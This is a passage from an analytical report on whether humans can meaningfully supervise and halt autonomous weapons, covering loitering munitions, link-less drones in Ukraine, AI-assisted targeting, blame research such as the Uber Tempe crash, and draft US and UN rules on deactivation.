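Bode and Watts also argue that the difference between consent and veto can disappear at such speeds. A system may formally need approval, but an operator with only a few seconds to respond has, in practice, just a brief chance to object. This is true if the operator approves everything by habit, but if the operator freezes, a system that needs approval will not fire. By contrast, people involved in designing India's ballistic missile defence have described it as so automated that it may need a human only to abort an interception.

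The study argues more broadly that decades of this practice have lowered the standard of control that people expect. Software updates gradually moved tasks from crews to machines, and states came to treat the operator's smaller role as appropriate, though no government announced the change. Bode and Watts call this an emerging norm, and think it undermines diplomats' attempts at the United Nations to agree on what meaningful human control requires.

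There is some evidence that people accept weapons with little human control. Since 1987, American law has barred ballistic missile defences from using lethal fire without an "affirmative human decision", but nobody has defined the phrase. According to Hawley, who studied the Patriot accidents, a "warm body" at the console is enough to satisfy it. Even the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which wants a treaty against autonomous weapons, wrote in 2020 that the Phalanx gun and Israel's Iron Dome seemed to stay within the bounds of meaningful human control. It reasoned that these systems operate within tight limits, shoot at munitions rather than people, and allow a human to override them.

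There is good evidence that operators do less than they once did, but weaker evidence that this has led people to accept less control over other weapons. A catalogue of capabilities cannot show how a general or a diplomat came to accept less control. The campaign's reasoning also depended on what the guns shoot at, so someone who accepts Phalanx need not accept the same supervision for a weapon that targets people.

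### Loitering munitions that can break off an attack

A loitering munition is an expendable aircraft that circles over an area, finds a target with its sensors and crashes into it. Some can circle for hours, which seems to give a supervisor time that air defence does not. Bode and Watts (2023), in *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*, examined 24 models and found that manufacturers advertise most of them as needing an operator's approval for each strike. The manufacturers also say the operator can abort the strike if the situation changes.

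In some models, however, "abort" means that the weapon breaks off its own attack, not that a person halts it. The Harpy, made by Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI), searches for radar signals that match a list and dives at the source without human approval. If the enemy switches the radar off, the Harpy breaks off and goes back to circling. This does not protect people near a radar that stays on. Watts and Bode (2023), in *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue (v.1)*, cite press reports that Taiwan's Chien Hsiang works the same way.

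IAI says an operator chooses the Harop's target using live video from its camera. Bode and Watts identify four points of control: the operator chooses the area where the munition circles, can redirect it on the way, inspects the target before authorising the attack, and can call off the dive. The operator could therefore stop the attack if a bus pulled up beside the target, which the pilot in the earlier example cannot do because the missile cannot be recalled.

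The claims about how late an operator can abort an attack all come from the manufacturer, IAI. Its sales brochure, *HAROP* (2025), says operators can abort an attack "if required" but gives no time limit. Vayu Aerospace's *IAI's family of loitering attack systems* quotes an unnamed IAI source who said the Harop can abort seconds before striking. Janes reported IAI's statement that operators of a smaller model, the Mini Harpy, keep control "up to the last moment" and can stop an attack at any stage.

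| Munition | Who picks the target | Who can abort | Latest moment claimed | Basis of the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy | The munition, from radar signals | The munition, if the radar switches off | Not given | IAI's publicity |
| Chien Hsiang | Possibly the munition, from radar signals | The munition, if the radar switches off | Not given | Press reports |
| Harop | The operator, from video | The operator | Seconds before the strike | IAI's brochure and an unnamed IAI source |
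| Mini Harpy, using its camera | The operator | The operator | The last moment | IAI's statement |
| Mini Harpy, homing on radar by itself | The munition | Unclear | Unclear | IAI's publicity |
| Green Dragon, a small Harop | The operator | The operator | Not given | IAI's publicity |

The clearest promises that a human can abort a strike apply to munitions whose operators have already chosen the target. The Mini Harpy can also attack radars autonomously, but Watts and Bode think IAI's promise of control up to the last moment applies to the mode in which a human approves the strike. An abort would matter most in the autonomous mode, where it would be the only human decision about that particular target.

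An abort command also has to reach the munition. The Harop brochure advertises immunity to jamming of satellite navigation, but the abort command travels over a separate data link. Delays on that link can also prevent an abort. If a child runs into view three seconds before impact and the video arrives a second late, the operator has two seconds to stop a munition that needs three to receive an order and pull up.

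Azerbaijan reportedly used the Harop against Armenian forces in 2016 and 2020, so there is public evidence that it hits targets. Evidence of aborted attacks would be harder to find, because they leave no wreckage and the video belongs to the armed force that flew the munition. IAI may well be right about what the Harop can do, but its publicity does not cover how often operators abort attacks or try to and fail.

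The requirement for human approval may also be easy to remove. *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* notes that loitering munitions usually operate with human approval but seem able to attack without it. Officials at AeroVironment, which makes the American Switchblade, have said the technology for a fully autonomous mission "pretty much exists today". The Polish company WB Group advertises that one operator can control up to ten of its Warmate munitions in a coordinated attack. At 15 seconds per target, checking ten targets in turn would take two and a half minutes.

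### Drones without a link in Ukraine

Over the front line in Ukraine, operators often lose the link they need to abort a strike. The Lieber Institute article cites the commander of Ukraine's drone forces, who describes a zone about 25 kilometres deep on each side of the line where drones make movement close to suicidal. Jamming there routinely cuts pilots off from their aircraft. Pilots are also prime targets, which gives both sides another reason to reduce the number they need.

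The usual way to deal with a lost link is to let the drone finish an attack that a human has begun. The pilot picks a target, and the drone's software locks on to it and continues the attack if the link breaks. Carey writes that the human contribution often ends hundreds of metres from impact. From then on the drone is like a fire-and-forget missile, a semi-autonomous weapon that nobody can halt. For a drone that locks on at 300 metres and flies at 30 metres per second, this would be the last ten seconds of flight.

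Some drones trail a fibre-optic cable that jammers cannot block, so the pilot can still call off an attack as long as the cable is intact. Other drones have no link to a pilot, and there are now two reports of such drones choosing their own targets and killing people.

The only source for the earlier case is Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer. He said that around the middle of 2024, ten drones in a test near Chasiv Yar, west of Bakhmut, switched to a "Terminator mode". According to the report described in Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), the drones cut their communications, searched for targets with onboard AI and killed Russian soldiers without further human input. The story became public only in June 2026, and Kyiv has not confirmed it.

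Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, is too confident in treating the test as established and putting the deaths at two or more. Kokhanovskyy was in a position to know and may be telling the truth, but as a drone developer he also gains from a reputation for advanced weapons. Ukraine's former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, has said the country is testing drones in Crimea that select their own targets. This makes the earlier test more plausible but doesn't confirm that it happened or killed anyone.

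The evidence for the second case is much stronger. On 6 July 2026 a small Russian Molniya drone flew towards a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, hit a wall and exploded. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men. Kramer (2026), in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, reports that Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and the forensic team that examined the wreckage believe people programmed the drone to fly to that station, where its software was to pick the exact target, probably propane tanks.

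They give several reasons. The drones had cameras but no antennas, and none of the six or so in the group was transmitting. Investigators found a small Nvidia computer inside, a model sold commercially for a few hundred dollars. Its contents were not encrypted, so they could see the terrain pictures used for navigation and code showing which objects it had been trained to attack. Reporters photographed the computers in two other drones from the attacks on the city, and Nvidia confirmed the model. *NYT* (2026), a summary by the Russian news site Meduza, adds that the article did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people.

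The deaths are hardly in doubt, and the missing antennas are good evidence that nobody could have halted the drone. The claim that software chose the final target depends more on how investigators from Ukraine, a party to the war, interpreted the code. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, said the deaths would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians. She called the Nvidia computer the best proof that Russia was experimenting with autonomous AI.

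But the lack of a link to a pilot may have contributed more to their deaths than the software's power to choose between a pump and a tank. The drone hit a wall on its way to the station, and a pilot watching through its camera might have steered around the wall or broken off the attack. The propane tanks at one particular station might even count as a "specific group" of targets under the Pentagon's definition, which would make the drone semi-autonomous even though nobody could stop it.

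Castellanos-Jankiewicz asks who intended these deaths, given that the operators chose a category of target and not a victim. That question is hard to answer for weapons that roam in search of anything matching a category. It seems easier here, because people chose the petrol station. Ukrainian officials say Russia has aimed these drones at civilian objects such as pumps and propane tanks, as well as at recruitment offices. Anyone who knowingly chose a civilian petrol station acted unlawfully before launch, and the drone's selection of which part to hit does not excuse that choice.

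Small Wars Journal warns that weapons without a link may leave no operator logs or video, which would make violations harder to prove. In Zaporizhzhia, much of the evidence came from the drones themselves. But investigators were lucky that some drones failed to explode and that the computer was not encrypted. Russia could easily encrypt it in future drones.

Carey proposes loading a map into such drones before launch. Commanders would divide the battlefield into cells and set how much autonomy each type of drone may have in each cell, and for how long. Near a hospital, only a drone with a high safety rating could choose a target. When the period ended, the drone would return to its most restricted mode. Like Wood's preset limits, this would leave a named person answerable for each boundary. It would not protect a family that entered an "empty" cell after the commander approved the map. It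 would also require drones that can determine their position even when their navigation drifts.

### Approving targets at high volume

Targeting software, by contrast, officially only recommends targets, and a person must approve before anyone attacks. The best-known account of how little this approval can mean is Yuval Abraham's *'Lavender'* (2024), in the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972. Six Israeli intelligence officers told Abraham about Lavender, a system that marked Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. At one stage it had marked as many as 37,000.

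The officers said they often spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising an attack, even though the army knew from a sample that the system was wrong about one time in ten. They used the time mainly to check that the person was a man, which would catch a mistake only if the software had picked out a woman. At that pace, an officer who approved 60 targets in a day would spend 20 minutes on them and could expect six to be mistakes.

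The Israeli military disputed this account. In a statement that *The Guardian* published in April 2024, it denied using AI to identify militants and described its systems as tools that help analysts. It said its rules require analysts to examine independently whether each target is lawful. The officers were anonymous, and outsiders cannot check their estimate against a log, but six people gave Abraham broadly consistent accounts. The rule does not show how long officers spent on each examination, so the military could have had the rule and the officers' estimate could still be accurate.

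In the American war with Iran that began in February 2026, Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system from Palantir, helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026). That averages about one target every 86 seconds, but reviewers may have had longer for each one, since many teams can work at once and some targets may have been prepared long before. As Small Wars Journal describes American practice, AI may help to detect, identify and rank targets, while a human decides whether to attack.

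One of the American strikes hit a school in the Iranian city of Minab and killed about 120 children. Newsweek reports that American officials have variously blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Outlook India reported in September that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. Maven reportedly ran Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played. By 26 November the Pentagon had not published its findings.

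These explanations can all be true together, but they point to different people:

- If the intelligence was out of date, whoever approved the strike may have checked the file carefully and still seen a military target. The inquiry should then look at the people responsible for keeping the file current.
- If somebody ignored a warning, that person may have had both the information and the time to stop the attack. This would be the strongest case for blaming an individual.
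- If staff relied too much on the software, the approver may be at fault for checking too little. So may the commanders who set a pace at which nobody could check properly.

Amodei's point that a human makes the final decision does not help to choose between the three cases, because it would be true in all of them.

Approval without time or independent information therefore raises the same question as a veto without them. An officer who approves attacks out of habit stops no more of them than one who never uses a veto. Carey calls such approval "laundering the machine's judgment through a human signature". The signature may even make blame less fair, because it suggests on the record that the officer made a considered decision to attack, even if they never stopped to think about the target.

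Commanders who plan strikes on buildings have less excuse for rushed supervision than commanders on a warship. A warship's crew must respond before an incoming missile hits, whereas a headquarters planning a strike can usually wait. If its officers have only 20 seconds for each target, that is mostly because somebody wanted more targets. Officers may also have a second chance to stop the attack. Some of Abraham's sources said that time could pass between an alert that a man had entered his home and the bombing of the house, and that officers did not always check whether he was still there.

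### What outsiders can find out

Wreckage can show that a drone had no antenna, but not how an army uses a weapon with several modes, because an interceptor looks the same in flight whether or not anybody approved it. Bode and Watts warn that their catalogues list reported capabilities, some of which crews may never use. The rules for when crews use each mode are usually secret and change with the situation.

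Official descriptions can be ambiguous even when accurate. In 2014 a British minister, Lord Astor of Hever, told Parliament that a human must authorise the release of weapons by defences such as Phalanx. British military doctrine describes Phalanx as able to destroy incoming rockets in automatic mode. The two statements are compatible if British crews never use that mode or if switching it on counts as authorisation, but these would be very different kinds of supervision.

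Sellers have reasons to describe the same product in different ways. In its Harop brochure, IAI promises both "autonomous platform operation" and a "man-in-the-loop attack", which may appeal to different buyers. South Korea has reportedly placed an armed sentry robot, the SGR-A1, on its border with the North. Researchers at California Polytechnic State University wrote in 2008 that the robot could fire in a fully automatic mode. Two years later, a spokesman for the manufacturer, Samsung Techwin, said it could not fire automatically.

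Leaks and battlefield reports help, but people usually come forward about practices that trouble them or make their side look good. An officer who spent an hour on a target and rejected it has less reason to call a journalist. The armed forces could settle many of these disputes from their own records if they logged when each target appeared, who approved or stopped the attack, and what that person had looked at before deciding. For Minab, such a record might show whether anyone had opened a recent picture of the building.

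## Who gets blamed when a supervisor does not intervene

A full record of the Minab strike might show who had a chance to stop it, but people could still blame somebody else. Defenders of supervised weapons expect blame to fall on a human who could have intervened. That expectation combines three claims that each need their own evidence: that people do blame the supervisor, that the supervisor deserves it, and that blaming one supervisor makes the next one more careful.

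### When a driver and a car both fail

The most detailed experiments on shared blame are about cars. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) asked Americans to judge imaginary crashes that killed a pedestrian. Most of the cars had a main driver and a second driver, who had to monitor the first and step in after a mistake. Each driver could be a human or a machine. The case most like a supervised weapon is one in which a machine drives at the pedestrian and the human monitoring it does nothing.

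Participants rated each driver on a 100-point scale. If only one driver had made a mistake, people mostly blamed that driver, whether human or machine. If both had, people blamed the human more in all five studies, but the size of the difference varied a lot:

| Study | What participants read | Participants | How much higher they rated the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Short descriptions of a crash | 786 | 16.9 points |
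| 2 | The same, with different cars for comparison | 382 | 17.5 points |
| 3 | A choice between hitting one pedestrian and hitting five | 389 | 3.6 points |
| 4 | A realistic newspaper article | 375 | 10.7 points |
| 5 | A realistic newspaper article | 2,000 | 2.6 points |

The fifth study is the best guide to American opinion because it used a nationally representative sample, while the others recruited participants from a website that pays people for small tasks. The gap of 2.6 points is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is small, and both drivers scored in the high sixties. The paper's title is therefore accurate but makes the effect sound larger than it probably is among the general public.

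In the second study, a car that drove itself with nobody monitoring it scored 75.6. A car that made the same mistake scored 59.5 when a human was supposed to be monitoring it and also failed to act. These scores combine ratings of the car and of the company that made it. If people judge weapons the same way, a navy or a manufacturer could attract less blame for faulty software just by seating someone at the console.

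The experiments did not vary how long the human had to react, so they cannot show whether people would excuse a supervisor who had only two seconds. Participants were asked only about the person in the car and the car or its maker, and nobody in the stories had a role like the warship captain's.

### Blame for military strikes

James Igoe Walsh's survey experiment, *Political Accountability and Autonomous Weapons* (2015), suggests that people also blame humans when an autonomous weapon has no supervisor. Participants still held political and military leaders responsible when such weapons were used, and they extended responsibility to the designers and programmers. Sparrow asked whether blaming anyone would be just, so the result does not refute him.

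Bertram Malle and colleagues studied a harder decision in *AI in the Sky* (2019). Their participants read about a human drone pilot, an autonomous drone or an AI system that could launch a missile at a terrorist compound and risk killing a child, or cancel the strike and risk a terrorist attack. Seventy-two percent were comfortable judging the AI morally, and 51 percent were comfortable judging the autonomous drone. Among these participants, more than 80 percent thought the strike should go ahead, whether the pilot, the drone or the AI was deciding.

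Participants blamed the human pilot more for cancelling the strike than for launching it, but this difference was much smaller for the machines. Malle and colleagues think people saw the pilot as part of a chain of command, which gave the pilot a justification for launching. Malle and Scheutz again report in a later review, *May Machines Take Lives to Save Lives?* (2021), that people expect the same decisions from humans and machines. They attribute the difference in blame to people's ability to imagine the pilot's situation and so accept the pilot's reasons.

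Cancelling corresponds to the operator's abort on the warship. An operator can cite the captain's orders to justify letting the ship fire, but must rely on their own judgement to justify an abort. However, most participants thought the pilot should launch, so the result does not show how people would judge someone who failed to stop an obvious mistake. The pilot also made the decision alone rather than supervising a machine that made it.

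In *The political viability of AI on the battlefield*, Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer (2025) designed survey experiments closer to the case of a supervised weapon. They varied how much the human and the machine each did, and measured how much Americans blamed the drone operator when a mistake killed civilians. To test whether people blame supervisors fairly, an experiment would also have to keep the veto the same and vary how long the operator had to use it, for example two seconds or two minutes.

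People's dislike of autonomous weapons may depend more on concern about mistakes than on worry about who will answer for them. *Algorithmic Aversion?*, a survey experiment with a large American sample, compared the effects of three concerns: that the weapons make errors, that nobody will be responsible, and that killing by machine is undignified. Beliefs about errors made the clearest difference to attitudes. A government could therefore win public support with a more accurate weapon without settling who is responsible for its remaining mistakes.

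### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that the human operator of an automated system can absorb blame in a similar way, which protects the reputation of the technology and of the people who built and managed it. Elish developed the idea mainly from two accidents.

The first is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away, but the control room had no direct display of how much was left. The operators relied on a misleading reading, concluded there was too much water, and shut off the emergency pumps. More than a third of the reactor's core melted. Newspapers, drawing on press releases from the plant's managers and the regulator, blamed human error. They gave less attention to the control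 room's design, or to managers who had kept the reactor running for weeks despite trouble with a clogged pipe.

The second is the loss of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic in 2009, which killed 228 people. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected. A junior pilot pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled. The nose then rose so steeply that the computer rejected the readings and stopped the stall warning. Whenever the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the computer accepted them again and the warning restarted. American news reports concentrated on the pilots' confusion. Airbus already knew that these sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, but not yet on this aircraft.

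Elish objects that the public account came to cover only the operators' mistakes and left out the people who had shaped the situation. She does not claim that the operators were blameless. The pilots of Flight 447 had about four minutes and should have known how to recover from a stall. Their case is less clear than that of a warship operator with half a second to act, because lack of time was not the main problem.

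Operators do not always take the blame. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave several patients massive overdoses because of a software error, and the press blamed the computer. Elish notes that its technicians could not see the fault and that the public learned of the accidents only after months of inquiries. She expects crumple zones to form soon after sudden, well-publicised accidents, especially when an operator appears to have been able to intervene.

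That account is plausible, but Elish chose the cases to illustrate the idea, so they cannot show how often it happens. The military record is mixed. Nobody punished the Patriot crews, but Iran imprisoned the commander of the unit that shot down Flight 752. Elish was also writing about public perceptions of blame, not legal liability. She did predict that self-driving cars would probably create moral crumple zones, and she discussed a crash in Arizona before anyone knew whether prosecutors would charge the driver.

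### The Uber test car in Arizona

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat to take over if the car failed. She was prosecuted, and no completed prosecution of a human supervisor is closer to the case of a supervised weapon.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the American agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last few seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never recognised her as a pedestrian. Uber had designed it not to brake hard if it could not fully avoid a collision, and relied on the driver to intervene instead. Vasquez looked down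 for about five seconds, looked up about one second before the impact, and began to steer away 0.02 seconds before it.

An attentive driver would have had more time, though not much. The car needed 2.1 seconds to stop under full braking. It was also coming out of a curve, and even a careful driver might not have looked towards Herzberg until the road straightened, 3.9 seconds before the impact. The NTSB therefore estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start braking. The average response time in the takeover experiments, a little under three seconds, falls within that range. A slower driver might still have hit Herzberg, but at a lower speed.

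The decision on charges went first to another county because the local prosecutor's office had previously worked with Uber. Yavapai County Attorney Polk (2019) wrote in a letter of 4 March 2019 that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for the company. She also recommended an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat would or should have seen. Polk then returned the case to the local office, which no longer had a conflict of interest because Uber was no longer a possible defendant.

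Polk gave no reasons for clearing Uber, as the law firm Jones Day (2019) pointed out, so it is unclear whether she thought the company had committed no crime or thought a prosecutor could not prove one. Her decision came eight months before the NTSB adopted its final report. Uber had already settled with Herzberg's family, according to Fortune (2019), so the company did face some consequences.

Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020, as Shepardson reported for Reuters. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. According to Newsday (2023), the prosecutor said at the hearing that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", to watch the road, and her lawyer said that Uber had failed to take precautions and that, with only one person in the car, a crash was a matter of time.

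The case shows that a court can convict a supervisor for failing to stop a machine. Vasquez was prosecuted under ordinary criminal law, and the original charge required only negligence, which would not be enough for a war crime. Because she pleaded guilty, no jury decided how far Uber's choices reduced her guilt.

### Whether the driver deserved the blame

Vasquez meets the conditions for deserved blame better than most of the crews in the military accidents. She had a clear duty to watch the road, nothing blocked her view, and she probably had time to prevent the crash or make it less severe. The NTSB found that she had been streaming a video for the whole trip and had spent nearly a third of it looking down towards her phone. Her lawyers said the show was playing on a different phone and she was looking at a work messaging program, but either way she was not watching the road.

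Uber's managers had made this failure more likely and more dangerous:

- About five months before the crash, they cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. The remaining operator also had to record events on a tablet, which meant looking away from the road.
- They had a camera pointed at the operator but rarely reviewed the recordings.
- They disabled the emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car, to avoid possible interference with their own radar. Later tests suggested that it could have prevented the crash or reduced its force.

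The NTSB named Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing factor. The agency does not assign fault, so this ranking does not establish who was more to blame. It described long distraction as a typical effect of monitoring a machine that rarely fails, and judged that Uber had not done enough to prevent it. Her distraction was therefore her own failure, but also one that Uber should have expected.

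The case fits Elish's idea only in part. Prosecutors charged only Vasquez, and not the managers who had more control over the tests. But Vasquez could have done something about the machine's mistake. Uber could have deserved a great deal of blame and Vasquez still some, because blame is not a fixed amount to be divided between them. There is good evidence that she deserved some, but it comes from how much time she had and what she did with it, not from the fact that people blamed her. An operator who had only the last second before the crash to react would deserve much less blame, even if the public were just as angry.

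### Whether blame makes the next supervisor more careful

Uber made its testing safer after Herzberg's death. When it resumed testing in December 2018, it put two operators in each car again and left Volvo's emergency braking on. If an operator looked away from the road for several seconds, a new camera system alerted the operator and sent a report to a supervisor. Uber also changed its software to account for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk.

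Fear of being prosecuted like Vasquez cannot explain these changes, because she was not charged until 2020. Pressure on the company may have helped, since Uber itself was still under criminal review in December 2018. But Uber was also responding to a death, bad publicity and reviews it had commissioned, so nobody can say how much difference the threat of blame made. The improvements also made it easier to catch an operator who had stopped paying attention, rather than depending on operators to try harder.

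The best evidence that blame improves supervision comes from the accountability experiments, which found a benefit for students but not for airline pilots. Neither experiment tested whether people supervise better after seeing someone else punished.

Blame could also create bad incentives for supervisors. Awad and colleagues suggest that people might learn to drive in ways that shift blame to the machine, for example by not correcting its mistakes. Their first study gives some reason for concern, since its results imply a score of about 85 for a human who wrongly intervened and about 76 for one who wrongly did nothing. Because most halts of a reliable weapon are mistakes, an operator who wants only to avoid blame may decide it is safer never to halt it. Punishing only failures to halt would instead encourage the excessive caution that Chomanski fears.

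## What military policy and treaty drafts require of human supervision

Unlike blame after an attack, rules made in advance could give supervisors more time to stop it. They could require armed forces to build weapons that people can halt and to use them in ways that make halting them practical. Most official texts on autonomous weapons mention some means of stopping an attack, but they give much less detail on what supervisors need in order to use it.

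### The American directive

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires "appropriate levels of human judgment." This does not by itself require a way to halt a weapon after launch, since a commander can exercise that judgment by deciding to launch. Two of the directive's other requirements come closer to requiring one.

The first requires a weapon, once activated, to complete its attacks within the period and area that the commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must end the attack or get further input from an operator before continuing. The second requires that trained operators be able to understand the controls readily, see the system's status, and follow clear procedures for switching its functions on and off.

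The imaginary warship could meet both requirements and still shoot down an airliner. Firing at an airliner inside the ship's permitted area and during the permitted hours would breach no limit, so the rule against straying outside those limits wouldn't require the system to stop or ask the operator. A large, clearly labelled off switch would satisfy the rule on controls, even if the operator had five seconds for a check that takes fifteen. The directive's definition of a supervised weapon mentions stopping it before the damage becomes unacceptable, but the directive sets no minimum time that a person must have to do so.

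Supervision also affects how much scrutiny a weapon gets. Senior Pentagon officials normally review an autonomous weapon before formal development begins and again before the armed forces receive it. The directive exempts from these reviews supervised weapons that defend bases, ships and vehicles against attacks that are very fast or come in large numbers, provided the weapons target objects and not people. The 2023 version extended this exemption to the defence of uncrewed vehicles. Exempt weapons still need testing and legal review.

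There are good reasons for the exemption. Navies have used such defences for decades, and a slow approval process could leave crews unprotected. But the exemption eases approval because a supervisor is present, in the very situations where supervisors have the least time. If the Pentagon wants to rely on the supervisor this way, it could require the manufacturer to show how often trained crews stop a wrongful shot in a realistic test.

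### The Senate's draft law

The 2023 directive was still in force in the summer of 2026, when the Senate Armed Services Committee proposed to write its review process into law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes the committee's draft, which also tries to spell out what "appropriate levels of human judgment" involves. Weapons would have to:

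- allow human operators to supervise them
- include a method for intervening or ending their operation
- have fail-safe mechanisms that enable manual control
- give their controllers adequate monitoring data
- keep records of the data and logic they used to select targets

These requirements go further than the directive's. The monitoring data might give an operator some reason to doubt a label, and the records would help an inquiry find out why the software chose a target. The draft would also create a central collection of reports on failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. If crews reported each wrongful attack they stopped, the Pentagon could begin to estimate how many supervisors catch, which it cannot do from accident reports.

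The draft is less clear about weapons that lose their link. A drone with no antenna, like the one that hit Zaporizhzhia, could hardly "allow for supervision". A drone that a pilot supervises until jamming cuts the connection might comply, depending on whether supervision must remain possible throughout the attack. A fail-safe that hands control to a person does not help if that person cannot communicate with the drone. The committee was not trying to stop the armed forces from using autonomous weapons, since the same draft urges them to "maximize uses" of the technology.

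The committee finished its work on 10 June 2026. Its Republican majority accepted the provisions, which largely follow a bill by Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, into the annual defence bill. At that stage they were one committee's recommendation, since the defence bill becomes law only after the Senate and the House of Representatives agree on a text and the president signs it. The draft requires the Pentagon's operational testing office to check that weapons work as expected against an enemy who adapts, but the administration's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

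### Three international positions on deactivation

The International Committee of the Red Cross has included the power to halt a weapon in its treaty proposals since 2021. It wants to ban autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot adequately predict, and those that target people. It would allow the rest under limits on targets, duration, area and scale, along with "effective human supervision, and timely intervention and deactivation". The proposal does not set a time limit for "timely" or specify whether the time runs from when a target appears or from when a person understands what it is.

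The International Committee of the Red Cross also wants to reduce how often anyone has to halt an attack. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes restricting autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as missiles, tanks and warships. Unlike a warship, a civilian bus that becomes a lawful target while it carries soldiers may be an ordinary bus again by the time the weapon strikes. The restriction would therefore remove many cases in which someone has to call off an attack because the facts have changed. It would do less to protect an airliner that software has mistaken for a missile, because missiles would still be permitted targets.

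The United States launched its own set of non-binding principles, the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, in 2023, and dozens of governments have endorsed it. It calls for safeguards against failure, including the ability to respond to unintended behaviour, "for example by disengaging or deactivating deployed systems". Deactivation is only an example of such a safeguard. The declaration is more definite in calling for people who use or approve military AI to understand its capabilities and limitations well enough to make sound judgements and reduce the risk of automation bias, and for them to be trained accordingly.

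China has proposed the most direct connection between legality and the power to halt. In a 2022 working paper it divided autonomous weapons into unacceptable ones, which a treaty should ban, and acceptable ones, which humans must be able to suspend at any time. It gave the unacceptable kind five characteristics:

1. It is lethal.
2. No human intervenes or has control at any point in its task.
3. Nobody can terminate it once it has started.
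4. It attacks indiscriminately.
5. It learns from its surroundings and develops beyond what humans expect.

The natural reading of the list is that a weapon must have all five characteristics to be banned, and on that reading the ban would cover almost nothing. A radar-seeking munition with no link to its crew cannot be recalled, but it does not learn new abilities, so it would escape the ban. It would also fail the test for an acceptable weapon, and the paper does not make clear how such weapons should be treated. The rule would be much stronger if the third characteristic were sufficient by itself, but it would then cover many weapons that armies, including China's, may want to keep.

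### The UN experts' draft

Governments have negotiated over autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties that restricts particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. From 2024 to 2026 a group of government experts drafted "elements" for a possible agreement. Their draft of 18 December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and listed measures by which states should ensure it. They should:

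- operate the weapons under a responsible chain of command
- limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks a weapon can carry out by itself
- prevent the weapon from significantly changing its mission without human intervention
- make sure that people can deactivate it in a timely manner "and/or" that it can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself
- keep it within a defined perimeter and use it only against military objects

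The "and/or" matters for supervised weapons because a drone that destroys itself when its battery runs low would satisfy the clause even if nobody could stop it before then. Self-destruction prevents a lost munition from killing someone a week later, but it does not let anyone stop a mistaken attack in the first hour.

The same draft also addresses problems that have appeared in accidents and experiments. States should provide understandable interfaces, train people in what the weapon can and cannot do, test it in realistic simulations, and take measures against automation bias. They must also have effective ways to investigate and report possible violations of the law of war. If the United States and Britain had followed these provisions in 2003, the Patriot crews might at least have been better trained. The limit on the number of attacks is also useful because it requires a human to make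 a new decision before a weapon's errors can do unlimited harm.

Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records that the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, asked governments in 2025 whether the law always requires direct control or oversight while a weapon selects and attacks its target, or whether people can sometimes exercise control beforehand. The final session, from 31 August to 4 September 2026, showed how many governments preferred the second view.

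The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript, includes a debate over a proposed edit, apparently from Ireland, that would have had people "retain the capacity to give effect to that judgment" for as long as the weapon was operating. This came closest of the wordings under discussion to requiring a real chance to intervene, because an operator with a stop button but no time to press it cannot give effect to a judgement.

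Singapore objected that the proposal was unworkable and implied constant human control, which would contradict the idea of autonomy. Its delegate gave the example of air defence, arguing that when threats arrive in seconds, a human is unlikely to have the cognitive ability or the capacity to intervene meaningfully. Air defence is the main use of supervised weapons. If Singapore is right, it is often unfair to blame the operators of these systems for failing to halt them.

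However, Singapore's example does not justify dropping the capacity altogether. The warship's operator had about five seconds to judge a fast missile but forty-five for an object moving at airliner speed. A rule could require the capacity wherever the target's speed allows it, and stricter advance limits where it does not. The captain would then have to determine which requirement applied.

Israel accepted the phrase "control and human judgment" but had opposed the earlier wording, "human judgment and control", because people might read it as requiring continuing control over the weapon. Its delegate argued that humans can exercise judgment through design, mission planning and the decision to activate a weapon. Britain similarly wanted the text to allow for several kinds of control across a weapon's life, and said human mechanisms were only one part of these. Portugal had argued that control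 must be inherently human.

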